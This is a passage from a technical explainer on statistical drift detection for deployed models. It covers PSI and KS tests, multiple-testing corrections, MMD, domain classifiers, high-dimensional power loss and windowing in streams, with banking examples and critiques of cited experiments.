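
### The population stability index

The PSI is the most familiar measure of size in banking. With a share p of the reference window and a share q of the current window in each of B bins,

PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p/q)

Every term is positive or zero, since p − q and the logarithm have the same sign. The sum equals the KL divergence from p to q plus the KL divergence from q to p, so swapping the windows while keeping the same bins does not change it. For a normal feature whose mean shifts by δ standard deviations, the sum is close to δ² when the bins are fine enough.

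A PSI below 0.1 is commonly read as no significant change, 0.1 to 0.2 as moderate change and above 0.2 as significant change, though some set the upper threshold at 0.25. A PSI of 0.2 corresponds to a shift of about 0.45 standard deviations, three times the smallest shift the KS test can detect with 1,000 cases per window. This explains why the index missed smaller shifts in Evidently AI's experiment. With 100,000 values and an alarm threshold of 0.1, it detected drift only when the whole feature had shifted by more than 10% of its mean. When only a fifth of the cases shifted, it detected only a shift as large as the mean itself.

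The engineers also concluded that the PSI gives the same result at any sample size. That is roughly true of their samples, which began at 1,000 cases, but not of small ones. Chance differences between the windows always push the PSI above zero, and Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, builds on the formula that Yurdakul and Naranjo derived for their size. If nothing has changed and the bins are reasonably full, the PSI behaves approximately like

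(1/n + 1/m) · χ²

where χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. Its average is (1/n + 1/m)(B − 1). With ten bins and equal windows, the formula gives the following.

| Cases in each window | Average PSI without drift | Value exceeded 5% of the time | Chance that PSI exceeds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 35% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 1.8% |
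| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | practically zero |

If the reference window is very large, only the current window adds noise, and the same chances apply with half as many current cases. A fixed threshold of 0.2 can therefore raise false alarms anywhere from most of the time to never, depending on sample size. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023), on monitoring in banks, also concludes that fixed cut-offs indicate that a model needs rebuilding too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large.

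The version of the formula for a fixed, exactly known reference leaves out the term 1/n. Ba shows that applying it to two equal windows with five bins raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%. With the term included, simulated rates were 5.8% at 100 cases per window and 5.0% at 1,000.

Empty bins cause a different problem, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Software often replaces the zero with a small number, and the result depends on the number chosen. If a bin held 2% of the reference cases and holds none of the current ones, replacing zero with 0.0001 adds about 0.105 to the PSI, about half the usual alarm level. In a window of 50 cases, a category with a true share of 2% is missing more than a third of the time. For such data, Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each window with the average of the two and remains defined when a bin is empty.

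### Choosing the smallest change worth detecting

To plan a monitor, the bank can begin with the change it would want to know about and work back to the number of cases. Suppose it decides that a gap of Δ between the two cumulative distributions matters. At the point where the true gap is largest, the observed gap is a difference between two proportions, with a standard deviation of at most √(1/(2n)). The test raises an alarm if this one observed gap passes the threshold, and possibly in other cases too. Requiring that to happen at least 80% of the time leads to

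n ≥ 6.3/Δ²

in each window. A gap of five percentage points takes about 2,500 cases, and a gap of one point takes about 63,000. The rule is cautious because it covers every shape of change. For the shift of 0.1 standard deviations it asks for about 4,000 cases, where 2,300 already give a power of roughly 80%.

The bank can also use the calculation to interpret a month without an alarm. Ba advises against drawing any conclusion from such a month unless the test had at least 80% power to detect the smallest relevant change.

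For features with a fixed set of categories, Ba gives a sample-size rule based on the KL divergence. Let D now stand for the smallest divergence worth detecting. V₁ and V₂ measure how much noise the reference and current windows add to its estimate, and c is 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24 for α = 0.05 and a power of 90%. The current window then needs

m ≥ c² · n · V₂ / (nD² − c² · V₁)

cases. The worked example is a banking chatbot that sorts customers' requests into five kinds. Between one week and the next, the share of questions about balances rose from 25% to 33%, which made up most of a divergence of 0.018. The operator wants to be able to detect 0.015, and last week's reference has 5,000 requests. With V₁ and V₂ both about 0.035, the rule asks for about 2,400 requests a week. If the reference held fewer than about 1,600, the denominator would be negative, and no number of current requests would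 be enough.

This figure is higher than an operator needs for a simple alarm. The rule requires the estimated divergence to be large compared with its standard error, which is useful for stating how large the change is. Ba recommends the G-test, a close relative of the chi-squared test, for deciding whether to raise an alarm. The standard power calculation for that test gives about 570 requests for the same divergence and the same 90%.

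The chatbot example also shows that the usual PSI bands can be a poor guide to what a user cares about. The PSI for the two weeks is 0.036, well inside the "little change" band, although one customer in twelve now asks for something different. With 5,000 requests in each week, the G-test easily rejects the null hypothesis. Whether the operator should act depends on how the chatbot handles balance questions, which neither result measures. Ba's scale, on which a divergence of 0.01 to 0.05 is small, is also a rule of thumb, like the bands it replaces.

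### An experiment on days without drift

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (2026), Singh compared several detectors on data with no drift. The data were about 30,000 records from Adult Income, a standard census dataset with 14 features. On each of 30 consecutive simulated days, Singh drew a random batch from these records and compared it with the fixed reference. Singh repeated this with five random seeds at each batch size. The PSI used ten bins and an alarm level of 0.2.

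| Records per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 | Days with a KS alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 29.0 | 0.2 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The steep fall in PSI alarms roughly fits the theory, but alarms at 100 records are more frequent than the theory implies. With a large reference, the chi-squared formula gives one feature a 1.8% chance of exceeding 0.2 at that batch size. Even if an alarm on any of the 14 features counted, alarms would occur on about 22% of days, but Singh observed them on 97%. Sparse bins are a likely reason. Many of the features are categorical, with some rare categories, and no program can divide those into ten equally full bins. The limit of about 200 records is therefore specific to this dataset and binning, and a feature with many rare categories may need more.

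The KS results are harder to interpret. The paper's text reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests, substantially reduced false alarms, but in the detailed results the KS counts with and without the correction are identical at every batch size. The paper also gives the corrected threshold for 14 features as 0.007, which is 0.05 divided by 7. Dividing by 14 gives about 0.0036. Across all ten batch sizes, the supposedly uncorrected KS test raised an alarm on 11 of 1,500 simulated days (0.7%), whereas a single test at α = 0.05 should do so on about 75. A rate of 0.7% is what one would expect if both runs had used the 0.007 threshold on one test a day, though tied values may also have lowered it. The experiment is good evidence that the PSI fails on small batches, but it provides little evidence about how often an uncorrected KS test gives false alarms or what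 a correction would change.

Singh also measured detection by gradually raising the ages in the data over ten days, with 200 records a day. When the final rise was 5 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 30% of the days in the drift period and the PSI on 40%. When it was 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of those days and the PSI on 84%, and the first alarm came after an average of 2.0 days for the KS test and 2.6 for the PSI. The two methods detected a large change in one feature about equally well at this batch size, where the PSI gives few false alarms.

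## How are many features or images tested?

A loan application can have dozens of features and a small photograph thousands of pixel values, but the KS test compares only one column at a time. The simplest solution is to run it on every column, but this misses changes that affect only the relationships between columns. Joint tests can detect such changes, but they take more computation and lose power as the number of features grows.

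### One test per feature

Suppose the bank runs a KS test on each of 50 features every month with α = 0.05. If nothing has changed and the features are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm each month is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction. With K features, the bank raises an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, which here is 0.001. Each test then has at most an α/K chance of a false alarm. The chance that at least one of K events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the overall false-alarm rate is at most K · α/K = α, even if the features depend on each other.

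The correction reduces power moderately, because the KS threshold grows only with the square root of ln(2K/α). With 1,000 applicants in each window and 50 features, the critical value of D rises from 0.061 to 0.087. The bank needs about twice as many cases to bring it back to 0.061, or a little under three times as many with 1,000 features. The correction is stricter than necessary when features largely repeat one another. If all 50 were copies of the same income column, the false-alarm rate would be 0.1% instead of 5%.

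Bonferroni is suited to testing whether anything has changed. To find which features have changed, many monitoring tools use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most k·α/K, where k is its position in the list, and flags that feature and all those before it. With α = 0.05 and five features with p-values of 0.003, 0.012, 0.025, 0.2 and 0.6, Bonferroni flags only the first, because its threshold is 0.01. Benjamini–Hochberg flags the first three, because 0.025 is below 3 × 0.01. However, it allows some false flags and limits only their expected share of all flags. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* (2026) reports that, in a test on 20 synthetic features, five of which had drifted, KS tests with this correction found all five once the drift was large enough, and flagged nothing when there was no drift.

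With the Bonferroni rule, one unsuitable column is enough to set off an alarm. If the bank includes the application number, which only ever increases, every current value exceeds every reference value and D is 1 every month. Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, found a less obvious case in a table of 137.5 million rows from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. They cut the table into 50 consecutive blocks, compared each with a fixed reference, and artificially altered one column in some of the later blocks. The KS tests with Bonferroni correction raised an alarm in every block, altered or not. Two columns of identifiers, with about 5.9 million and 183,000 distinct values, gave a D of about 0.20 throughout, while the altered column gave about 0.06. The team had compared the first rows of each block and of the reference instead of drawing random samples, and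 they have not yet worked out whether the identifiers or the sampling caused the problem. Leaving out identifiers and sampling at random are both easy precautions.

### A change that no single feature shows

Suppose the bank rescales income and existing debt so that each follows a standard normal distribution. In the reference year their correlation is 0.8, because people who earn more also tend to borrow more. Later the correlation is −0.8, so people who earn more tend to borrow less. Each feature still follows a standard normal distribution, so the true KS gap is 0 for both. No per-feature test can detect this change, however many cases the bank collects.

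The sum of the two features does change. Its variance is 2 + 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so it falls from 3.6 to 0.4. The old and new cumulative curves are farthest apart at about 0.99 on either side of zero, where the gap is

D = Φ(0.99/0.63) − Φ(0.99/1.90) ≈ 0.24

A KS test on either the sum or debt minus income reaches its critical value with only about 63 cases in each window, but the bank would have to know in advance which combination to test. Fifty features form 1,225 pairs, and a change can also involve three or more features.

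Per-feature tests can miss a change in how features are related. Hinder and colleagues generated streams of 750 cases with five features, and in some streams only the relationship between two features changed. Per-feature KS tests separated the changed stretches from the unchanged ones hardly better than chance, and kernel-based tests did clearly better.

Tan and colleagues simulated 100 features and gave every method roughly the same computing budget, which allowed the KS tests to process about 88,000 cases per window. With Bonferroni correction, they missed none of the shifts that moved the mean of every feature by 0.01 to 0.04 standard deviations. When all the correlations between features instead rose from 0 to between 0.05 and 0.08, they missed the change in 91–99% of runs. A test that ignored the data and raised alarms at random 5% of the time would do about as well. (The paper's formula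 also moves the mean of every feature by a full standard deviation in this scenario. KS tests would have caught that at once, so it is presumably a misprint.)

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares cases on all their features together. It relies on a *kernel*, a function that measures how similar two cases are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/γ²)

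where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between cases a and b, and γ is the *bandwidth*. Identical cases have a similarity of 1, and cases much farther apart than γ have a similarity near 0. If r and r′ are two different reference cases, and c and c′ two different current cases, then

MMD² = average k(r, r′) + average k(c, c′) − 2 · average k(r, c)

If both windows come from the same distribution, two cases from different windows are on average as similar as two from the same window, and the expected value of the formula is 0. With the Gaussian kernel, the underlying MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough data the test can detect any change in P(X), including a change in correlation.

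Here is a case small enough to compute by hand. Suppose income and debt can each be only high (1) or low (−1). The reference window holds two applicants at (1, 1) and two at (−1, −1), and the current window holds two at (1, −1) and two at (−1, 1). Both windows contain two high and two low values of each feature, so D is 0 for both. Two applicants at the same corner of the square are at distance 0, those at neighboring corners at distance 2, and those at opposite corners at distance 2.83. With γ = 2, their similarities are 1, 0.368 and 0.135. Each applicant shares a window with one applicant at the same corner and two at the opposite corner, so the average similarity within a window is (1 + 2 × 0.135)/3 = 0.424. Every pair from different windows sits at neighboring corners, so the average similarity between windows is 0.368. Therefore

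MMD² = 0.424 + 0.424 − 2 × 0.368 = 0.111

The permutation test described earlier gives the p-value. The program can reuse the similarities for every reshuffle, because reshuffling only changes which pairs are in the same window. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight applicants into two groups of four, 22 give an MMD² of 0.111 or more, so p = 22/70 = 0.31. Eight applicants are too few to show a change. With ten applicants at each corner, MMD² is 0.35, and far fewer than one in a thousand divisions give a value that high.

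Four of the 22 divisions put everyone with a high value of one feature in the same window, and their MMD² is 0.65. With this kernel, a change in one feature therefore produces a much larger MMD² than an equally complete change in the relation between two features.

The result also depends on the bandwidth, γ. Almost every pair of cases has a similarity near 0 if γ is much smaller than the typical distance between cases, and near 1 if it is much larger. The usual default is the *median heuristic*, which sets γ to the median distance between all pairs of cases, as in the example. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, point out that no theory explains when this is a good choice.

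The name MMD comes from another definition of the same quantity. Any function of a case has an average in the reference window and an average in the current window. MMD is the largest difference between these two averages over a class of smooth functions of limited size. The KS statistic D has the same form, but its functions are steps that equal 1 up to some value of one feature and 0 above it, so it cannot detect changes in how features combine.

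MMD takes much more computation than the KS test because it compares pairs of cases. Two windows of 1,000 cases contain about 2 million pairs, and two windows of 100,000 contain about 20 billion. Tan and colleagues reduce the work by splitting the data into batches. They measure the MMD from each batch of training data to a batch of reference data and to a batch of current data, then use a paired t-test to check whether the two distances differ on average. Because the method only compares cases within batches and needs no permutations, it could process 10,000 cases per window with the same amount of computation that an ordinary permutation test needed for 100. Batched MMD missed the change in 63% of runs when the correlations rose to 0.05 and in 3% when they rose to 0.08. The permutation version missed it in about 90% of runs at both levels. An estimate of the KL divergence, computed in the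 same batches, missed only 5% at 0.05 and none at higher correlations. Batched MMD missed the smallest shift of the mean in 96% of runs, far more often than the KS tests did.

Another shortcut, *random Fourier features*, converts each case into a few hundred numbers by applying randomly chosen cosine waves to it. The squared distance between the two windows' averages of these numbers approximates MMD², and the computation needed grows only in proportion to the number of cases. *Cloud-Native Evaluation-as-a-Service* compared windows of 500 cases with 768 features per case, and the approximation led to the same decision as exact MMD in all three scenarios.

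Pullu and colleagues used this approximation on the Trendyol table, where comparing a block of 2.75 million rows with the reference took about 2.7 seconds. When they changed 5–10% of the values in one column, it raised an alarm in 80% of the affected blocks and 3% of the unaffected ones. When they changed less than 0.6%, it detected nothing. They set the alarm threshold using some of the same unaffected blocks, so 3% probably understates the false-alarm rate. The only column they changed was an artificial label, so a monitor without access to that label would have had nothing to detect.

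### Training a model to tell old from new

A *domain classifier* tests for drift by checking whether a model can tell the two windows apart. If they come from the same distribution, no rule can do this better than guessing. The bank labels every reference case 0 and every current case 1, trains a model on half of each window to predict this label from the features, and counts how many of the remaining cases the model assigns to the correct window. If nothing has changed and the windows are of equal size, each answer is right with probability 1/2, so a binomial test gives the p-value. The bank has to use held-out cases because a flexible model can memorize its training cases.

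With 1,000 cases in each window, half of the 2,000 cases are held out, and the test is significant at the 5% level if the domain classifier gets at least 532 of those 1,000 right. With 100 cases in each window, it needs at least 61 right out of 100. With 10, it needs at least 9 right out of 10, after training on only five cases from each window. Domain classifiers are therefore a poor choice for very small samples.

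The kind of model determines which changes the test can detect. In the example with income and debt, the best possible rule assigns applicants to the reference window if both features are above average or both are below, and it is right 80% of the time. A single cut-off on the sum of the two features is right at most (1 + D)/2 = 62% of the time. Logistic regression, which weights each feature separately, learns nothing from a large sample, because the average of each feature is the same in both windows. In experiments by Hinder and colleagues, a domain classifier based on logistic regression beat one based on random forests when the data simply shifted, but did no better than guessing when only the correlation changed. Of the models they tried, a nearest-neighbor classifier was the best on one dataset with a changed correlation and the worst on the simple shift.

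Domain classifiers can help explain an alarm. The bank can look at the current applicants that the classifier was most confident were current, and see what is new about them.

### Why more features can mean less power

Unchanged features add noise to a joint test and can hide the ones that have changed. Reddi and colleagues argue that kernel tests can perform poorly when there are many features. The belief that they work well with any number of features came partly from a theorem that the error in estimating MMD² does not grow with the number of features d. But even an accurate estimate does not help if the true value shrinks towards zero as d grows.

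The other source was the design of simulations. Suppose that all features follow independent normal distributions and that every mean shifts from 0 to 1. Each new feature then adds evidence, and the KL divergence between the old and new distributions grows in proportion to d, so the power of the test hardly falls as d increases. Reddi and colleagues argue that a fair comparison keeps the KL divergence constant, for example by shifting the mean of only one feature. When they did this in simulations, power fell as d grew, whichever bandwidth they used.

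They also explain the loss mathematically. If each of d independent normal features has a standard deviation of σ, the mean of one of them moves by Δ, and the bandwidth is about σ√d, as the median heuristic would choose, then

MMD² ≈ Δ² / (e · σ² · (d + 2))

where e is 2.718. For a shift of one standard deviation, this is about 0.03 with 10 features, 0.004 with 100 and 0.0004 with 1,000, while the KL divergence is 0.5 every time. The random variation of the estimate shrinks too, but only in proportion to 1/√d. A hundred times as many features therefore require roughly ten times as many cases for the same power. With a much smaller bandwidth, MMD² shrinks exponentially. The median heuristic was the best choice for this example, but not for features with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. There, with the matching Laplace kernel, larger bandwidths gave more power.

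Adding features reduces the power of per-feature KS tests less when a large change affects a single feature. For the same shift of one standard deviation, the true gap between the distributions equals the critical value at about 25 cases per window with one feature, 57 with 100 features and 72 with 1,000. Small changes are harder to find among many features, because with enough unchanged features at least one will have a low p-value by chance. Hinder and colleagues added irrelevant features to streams with weak changes, using windows of 75 or 125 cases. All the methods they tested got worse, and the per-feature KS tests quickly became useless.

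Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, studied the *energy distance*, a relative of MMD that uses the distances between cases directly instead of converting them to similarities. They proved that with many features and few cases, it detects only differences in the means and in the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all features. This happens because the squared distance between two cases adds up contributions from every feature, and over many features the sum is nearly the same for every pair. The energy distance would therefore miss a change in correlations that leaves each feature's mean and variance the same. They propose a different distance that preserves differences within small groups of features, with computing time that grows in proportion to the number of features. It can still miss a change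 in how features from different groups relate to each other.

Recent work tries to regain power by choosing the kernel more carefully. For large samples, the power of an MMD test depends mainly on the ratio of MMD² to the standard deviation of its estimate. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) derives this ratio for windows of different sizes, which are normal in monitoring, and recommends the kernel with the highest estimated ratio. The bank should choose the kernel on cases it does not use in the test itself. Permutation then keeps the false-alarm rate correct even if the choice was poor. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) instead improves power by breaking the difference between the two windows into many components and keeping only those that the sample is large enough to estimate well. With either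 method, the bank still needs more data to detect a weak change spread over many features.

### Testing a shorter description of each case

Another way to deal with many features is to replace each case with a shorter description, or representation, and test that. Principal components analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sums of features that vary most. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an input into a few numbers from which it can reconstruct the original, and the test uses those numbers. The model the bank is monitoring also supplies a representation. A classifier with ten classes produces ten probabilities, known as its softmax outputs, and the monitor can run a KS test on each, or compare the counts of predicted classes with a chi-squared test.

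Using the model's own outputs has a theoretical justification under label shift. Lipton, Wang and Smola showed that if the class shares change, the distribution of the model's predictions must change too, provided the model distinguishes the classes well enough. Under the same assumption, one can also estimate the new class shares from the predictions.

Without such an assumption, any representation that maps different inputs to the same value can hide a change. Suppose the bank's model predicts a 4% default rate for both young applicants with no debts and older ones with large debts. If one group replaces the other, the distribution of scores stays the same, which is a problem if the model is wrong about the new group. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) pairs a KS test on a classifier's scores with an MMD test on its embeddings, the network's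 internal features, because these can change even when the distribution of scores does not. Embeddings are less compressed than a score, but different inputs can still have the same embedding.

### The *Failing Loudly* experiments

The best-known comparison of these methods is *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They used two standard sets of small images in ten classes, MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixel values each) and CIFAR-10 (color photographs, 3,072 values each), and simulated ten kinds of shift. Three added random noise at different strengths, and three rotated, moved and zoomed the images at different strengths. The other four were adversarial changes (small alterations designed to fool a classifier), the removal of images from one class, and two combinations. Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images, and the tests used 10 to 10,000 images. They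 fitted the representations on training images but ran the tests on other images. This matters because a network is usually more confident about images it has trained on, and a test would flag that difference as drift.

The table gives the share of the simulated shifts that each method detected at α = 0.05.

| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on softmax outputs | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
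| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on an untrained autoencoder | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |
| Chi-squared test on predicted classes | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |

KS tests on the softmax outputs, with Bonferroni correction, were the best method overall. This surprised Rabanser and colleagues, who had expected the correction to make separate tests much weaker than joint ones. Anyone with a trained classifier therefore already has a fairly good drift detector. The chi-squared test, which uses only the predicted class, detected less than half as many shifts as the KS tests at 100 images, so keeping only the class discards a lot of information. The domain classifier did poorly up to 100 images, as expected from its binomial test, and then caught up.

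These percentages are averages over very different shifts, so they depend on which shifts the team chose to simulate. The best method detected the weakest noise in only 10% of runs even with 10,000 images, but it detected the strongest noise every time. The weak noise had a standard deviation of 1, compared with 100 for the strong noise, and would hardly be visible on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, so missing it probably matters little. The removal of images from one class is more worrying, because the tests detected it in only 7% of runs with 100 images and 70% with 10,000. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect, with a detection rate of 66% at 10,000 images.

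Rabanser and colleagues also ran the tests on the original division of MNIST into training and test images, which researchers generally treat as random, and detected a difference. The images that the domain classifier rated most distinctive were often sixes, which on average leaned slightly further to the right in the training set than in the test set. KS tests on the pixels of the sixes gave a smallest p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of about 6 × 10⁻⁵. The difference was real but did not harm the classifier's accuracy. In another experiment, the tests correctly detected a difference between photographs of objects taken from one range of angles and photographs taken from the opposite range, and the classifier again worked equally well on both.

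Pullu and colleagues repeated part of the study in 2026. They tested KS on raw pixels, KS on random projections (weighted sums of pixels with random weights) and MMD, and their detection rates differed from the original ones by 3 to 5 percentage points on average. They did not repeat the KS tests on softmax outputs, so they did not check the study's main result. In their tests with 1,000 images, all three methods always detected the combined shifts on MNIST but detected them only about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10. MMD detected 7% of adversarial changes on CIFAR-10, and neither KS method detected any. In the original study, KS tests on the softmax outputs detected 83% of adversarial changes at the same sample size, averaged over both datasets. Adversarial changes barely alter the distribution of any one pixel but are designed to change the classifier's output, so they are much easier to detect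 by testing the output.

Later simulations have narrowed the conclusion that separate tests are about as good as joint ones. Noise, rotation and zoom alter the distributions of individual pixels or outputs, which a per-feature test can detect. When only the correlations changed, per-feature tests failed almost completely in experiments by Tan and colleagues and by Hinder and colleagues. Hinder and colleagues therefore advise relying on them only if a change confined to correlations is very unlikely or would matter little.

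## What happens when the test is repeated on a stream?

A significance level of 0.05 limits the chance of a false alarm in a single test to 5%. A monitor repeats the test every day, or after every new case, for as long as the model is in use, so false alarms accumulate.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose the bank runs one KS test a day at α = 0.05 and the data don't drift. It can expect 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. If the bank tests twenty independent features each day, it can expect at least one false alarm on 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of days, or about 19 days out of 30.

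A Bonferroni correction across the features brings the daily false alarm rate back to at most 5%, but the bank still gets up to 1.5 false alarms a month on average. If it knew how long the monitor would run, it could also divide α by the number of days. Without an end date, it can give each day a smaller share than the last, such as α = 0.03/t² on day t, because these shares always add up to less than 0.05. However, the threshold for an alarm then rises over time. With 1,000 cases in each window, the critical value of D grows from 0.061 for a single test to 0.126 on day 365.

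The 79% figure also assumes that the daily tests are independent, which they aren't if they all use the same reference window. If that window happens to contain too few low incomes, every later day looks slightly unusual beside it. The average is still 1.5 false alarms a month, but they cluster, so some banks get several and others get none. A large reference window reduces this effect.

False alarms cluster much more when a monitor tests after every new case, because consecutive windows share all but one of their cases. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, ran such a monitor on unchanged, normally distributed data with α = 1/1000. Independent tests would raise their first false alarm after about 1,000 cases on average. With a reference of 3,000 values, the actual average was 11 times longer for a current window of 100 and 72 times longer for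 a current window of 500.

Cobb and Van Looveren count the reduction in false alarms as a fault, because the detector is less sensitive than its user agreed to. The user can't tell by how much, since the factor depends on the window sizes and the test. They recommend thresholds that account for the overlap. The bank can find one by drawing many artificial streams from its reference data, running the monitor on each, and adjusting the threshold until false alarms come as often as it is willing to accept.

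### Choosing the windows

The reference window can stay fixed, slide, or grow as new cases arrive. The current window nearly always slides, and its length determines how fast the monitor reacts and how small a change it can detect.

Suppose the reference is fixed and very large, and applicants' incomes suddenly change. After k new cases, a window of the latest w cases mixes old and new incomes, so its true gap from the reference is only k/w of its final size. The table uses the 5% threshold for a single test.

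| Current window | New cases before a shift of one standard deviation reaches the threshold | Smallest lasting shift that reaches it (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 112 | 0.11 |
| 10,000 | 355 | 0.034 |

The longest window needs ten times as many new cases to detect a large change, but it can detect a change a tenth as large. The bank can run a short and a long window side by side if it divides α between them.

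A sliding reference hides more slow drift when the windows are shorter. Suppose the bank gets 100 applicants a day and their average income rises steadily by one standard deviation over a year. Adjacent months then differ by about 0.083 standard deviations. For windows of 3,000 cases, the KS test's threshold corresponds to a difference of 0.088, so the test would raise an alarm in some months and not in others. Adjacent weeks differ by only 0.019, while the threshold for windows of 700 cases corresponds to 0.18. A bank that compared each week with the previous one would almost never get a genuine alarm, but a fixed reference from the start of the year would show nearly the whole shift by December.

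Adaptive methods set the window length from the data. ADWIN, the detector from the mortgage example, splits its window at many points and compares the averages before and after each split. The window grows until a split shows a clear difference, and then ADWIN drops the oldest cases. The window is therefore long while the data are stable and short after a change. Testing many splits requires a stricter threshold for each.

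KSWIN, a method from *Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020), applies the KS test in a sliding window, comparing the newest cases with an equally large random sample of the older ones. The paper warns that the test becomes too sensitive on long streams if the windows are large, so they are usually kept small. The defaults in scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.KSWIN* are a window of 100, a test on 30 cases against 30, and α = 0.005. At this α, D has to reach 14/30, or 0.47, which corresponds to a shift of about 1.25 standard deviations. KSWIN with these settings is therefore suited to detecting large, sudden changes.

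### The window dilemma

In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that a detector's results depend on where the windows fall as well as on the process that produced the data. In their example, values come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that rises in steps from 0 to 10 over 100 units of time. A detector has to split this period at some point k and compare the two parts.

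If k is close to the start, the first part approximates the starting distribution well, but the second mixes values from almost the whole climb. If k is close to the end, the reverse happens. The usual choice is the midpoint, but the averages of the two parts differ by about 5 wherever the split falls, because each part averages over its own share of the climb. The true starting and ending distributions are 10 apart. Measuring that full change would take two short windows at the far ends, and choosing them requires already knowing how the mean moved.

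Gower-Winter and colleagues conclude that an alarm shows only that this particular division of the data looked like drift. They also argue that users usually cannot check an alarm, because real streams have no record of when their distribution changed. Researchers therefore mostly test detectors on synthetic data or on real data with artificial changes.

Part of this conclusion is too strong. If nothing has changed, every split compares two samples from the same distribution, so a valid test on independent cases keeps its false-alarm rate at any split chosen in advance. An alarm is then evidence of a change, although it gives little information about the size or timing. The argument is a stronger objection to drift measurements, such as a chart of D over time, because a different window length can produce a very different chart of the same events. Gower-Winter and colleagues also compare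 ways of retraining models, which concerns whether alarms are useful, not whether they are correct.

### When a weekly pattern averages out

Suppose 18% of the bank's weekday applicants and 25% of its weekend applicants have low incomes, and the bank receives the same number of applicants every day. Over a whole week the share is (5 × 18 + 2 × 25)/7 = 20%. If both windows span whole weeks, each has a true share of 20%, so no test can find a difference between them, however many cases the bank collects. If the weekday share later falls to 16% and the weekend share rises to 30%, the weekly average is still 20% and the monitor raises no alarm.

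Comparing single days with the whole reference has the opposite problem. With 1,000 applicants a day, the gap of five percentage points would trigger an alarm on most Saturdays and Sundays. These alarms are useless because the model has already been trained on weekend applicants. Cobb and Van Looveren describe a similar case, a model that classifies photographs of animals. A batch of night-time pictures always differs from a reference that includes daytime pictures, so a strict test raises an alarm every night. They propose including the context in the test, here the time of day, and counting only the differences that the context does not explain. The bank can more simply compare Saturdays with Saturdays.

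The survey by Hinder and colleagues cites a theoretical argument that windows almost never cancel a change exactly. The argument holds for randomly placed boundaries, but people deliberately choose windows of whole weeks, which can cancel out a weekly pattern. A sampling schedule can also hide a pattern. The KSWIN paper gives the example of a stream that alternates between two states and a monitor that samples it at regular intervals, always catching the same state.

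### Drift as dependence on time

Hinder, Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *A probability theoretic approach to drifting data in continuous time domains*, found a definition of drift that involves no windows. They attach to each case X the time T at which it arrived, and prove that the process drifts if and only if X and T are statistically dependent. Independence means that, for every set of cases A and every period W,

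P(X in A and T in W) = P(X in A) · P(T in W)

If the distribution of applicants is the same at all times, the time of an application gives no information about the applicant, and the equation holds. If the distribution differs between two periods, the equation fails for at least one choice of A and W. In the weekly example, low-income weekend applicants would be 2/7 × 20% = 5.7% of the total under independence, but they are 2/7 × 25% = 7.1%. The process therefore drifts by this definition, even though whole weeks look identical.

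A monitor can therefore replace the two-sample test with a test of whether the cases in a single window are independent of their arrival times. The detector of Hinder and colleagues uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, which relies on kernels, as MMD does. It computes one table of similarities between cases and another between their arrival times. The statistic is large if cases that arrived close together tend to resemble each other. Shuffling the arrival times gives a p-value. The detector adds each new case to the window. Whenever the test finds dependence, the detector drops the oldest cases until the test no longer finds it or the window reaches a minimum size.

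The two-sample test is a special case that reduces time to two values, reference and current. Keeping the actual times lets the detector find gradual or recurring changes without choosing a split. According to the 2023 survey, this flexibility usually requires more data for the same certainty. The kernel for time also matters, because one that treats all the days in a month as nearly the same moment would barely detect weekend changes.

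The same theory partly justifies methods that split the window. Hinder, Artelt and Hammer prove that if a process drifts over some period, the distributions before and after at least one moment in that period differ. In a window from Monday to Sunday, the boundary between Friday and Saturday would be such a moment. A method that searches over splits, such as ADWIN, can therefore in principle find any drift, although it needs more computation.

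The definition also covers labeled data. If the relation between inputs and labels changes, the label Y depends on T even among cases with the same X, and testing for this dependence requires labels.

### Updating the KS test one case at a time
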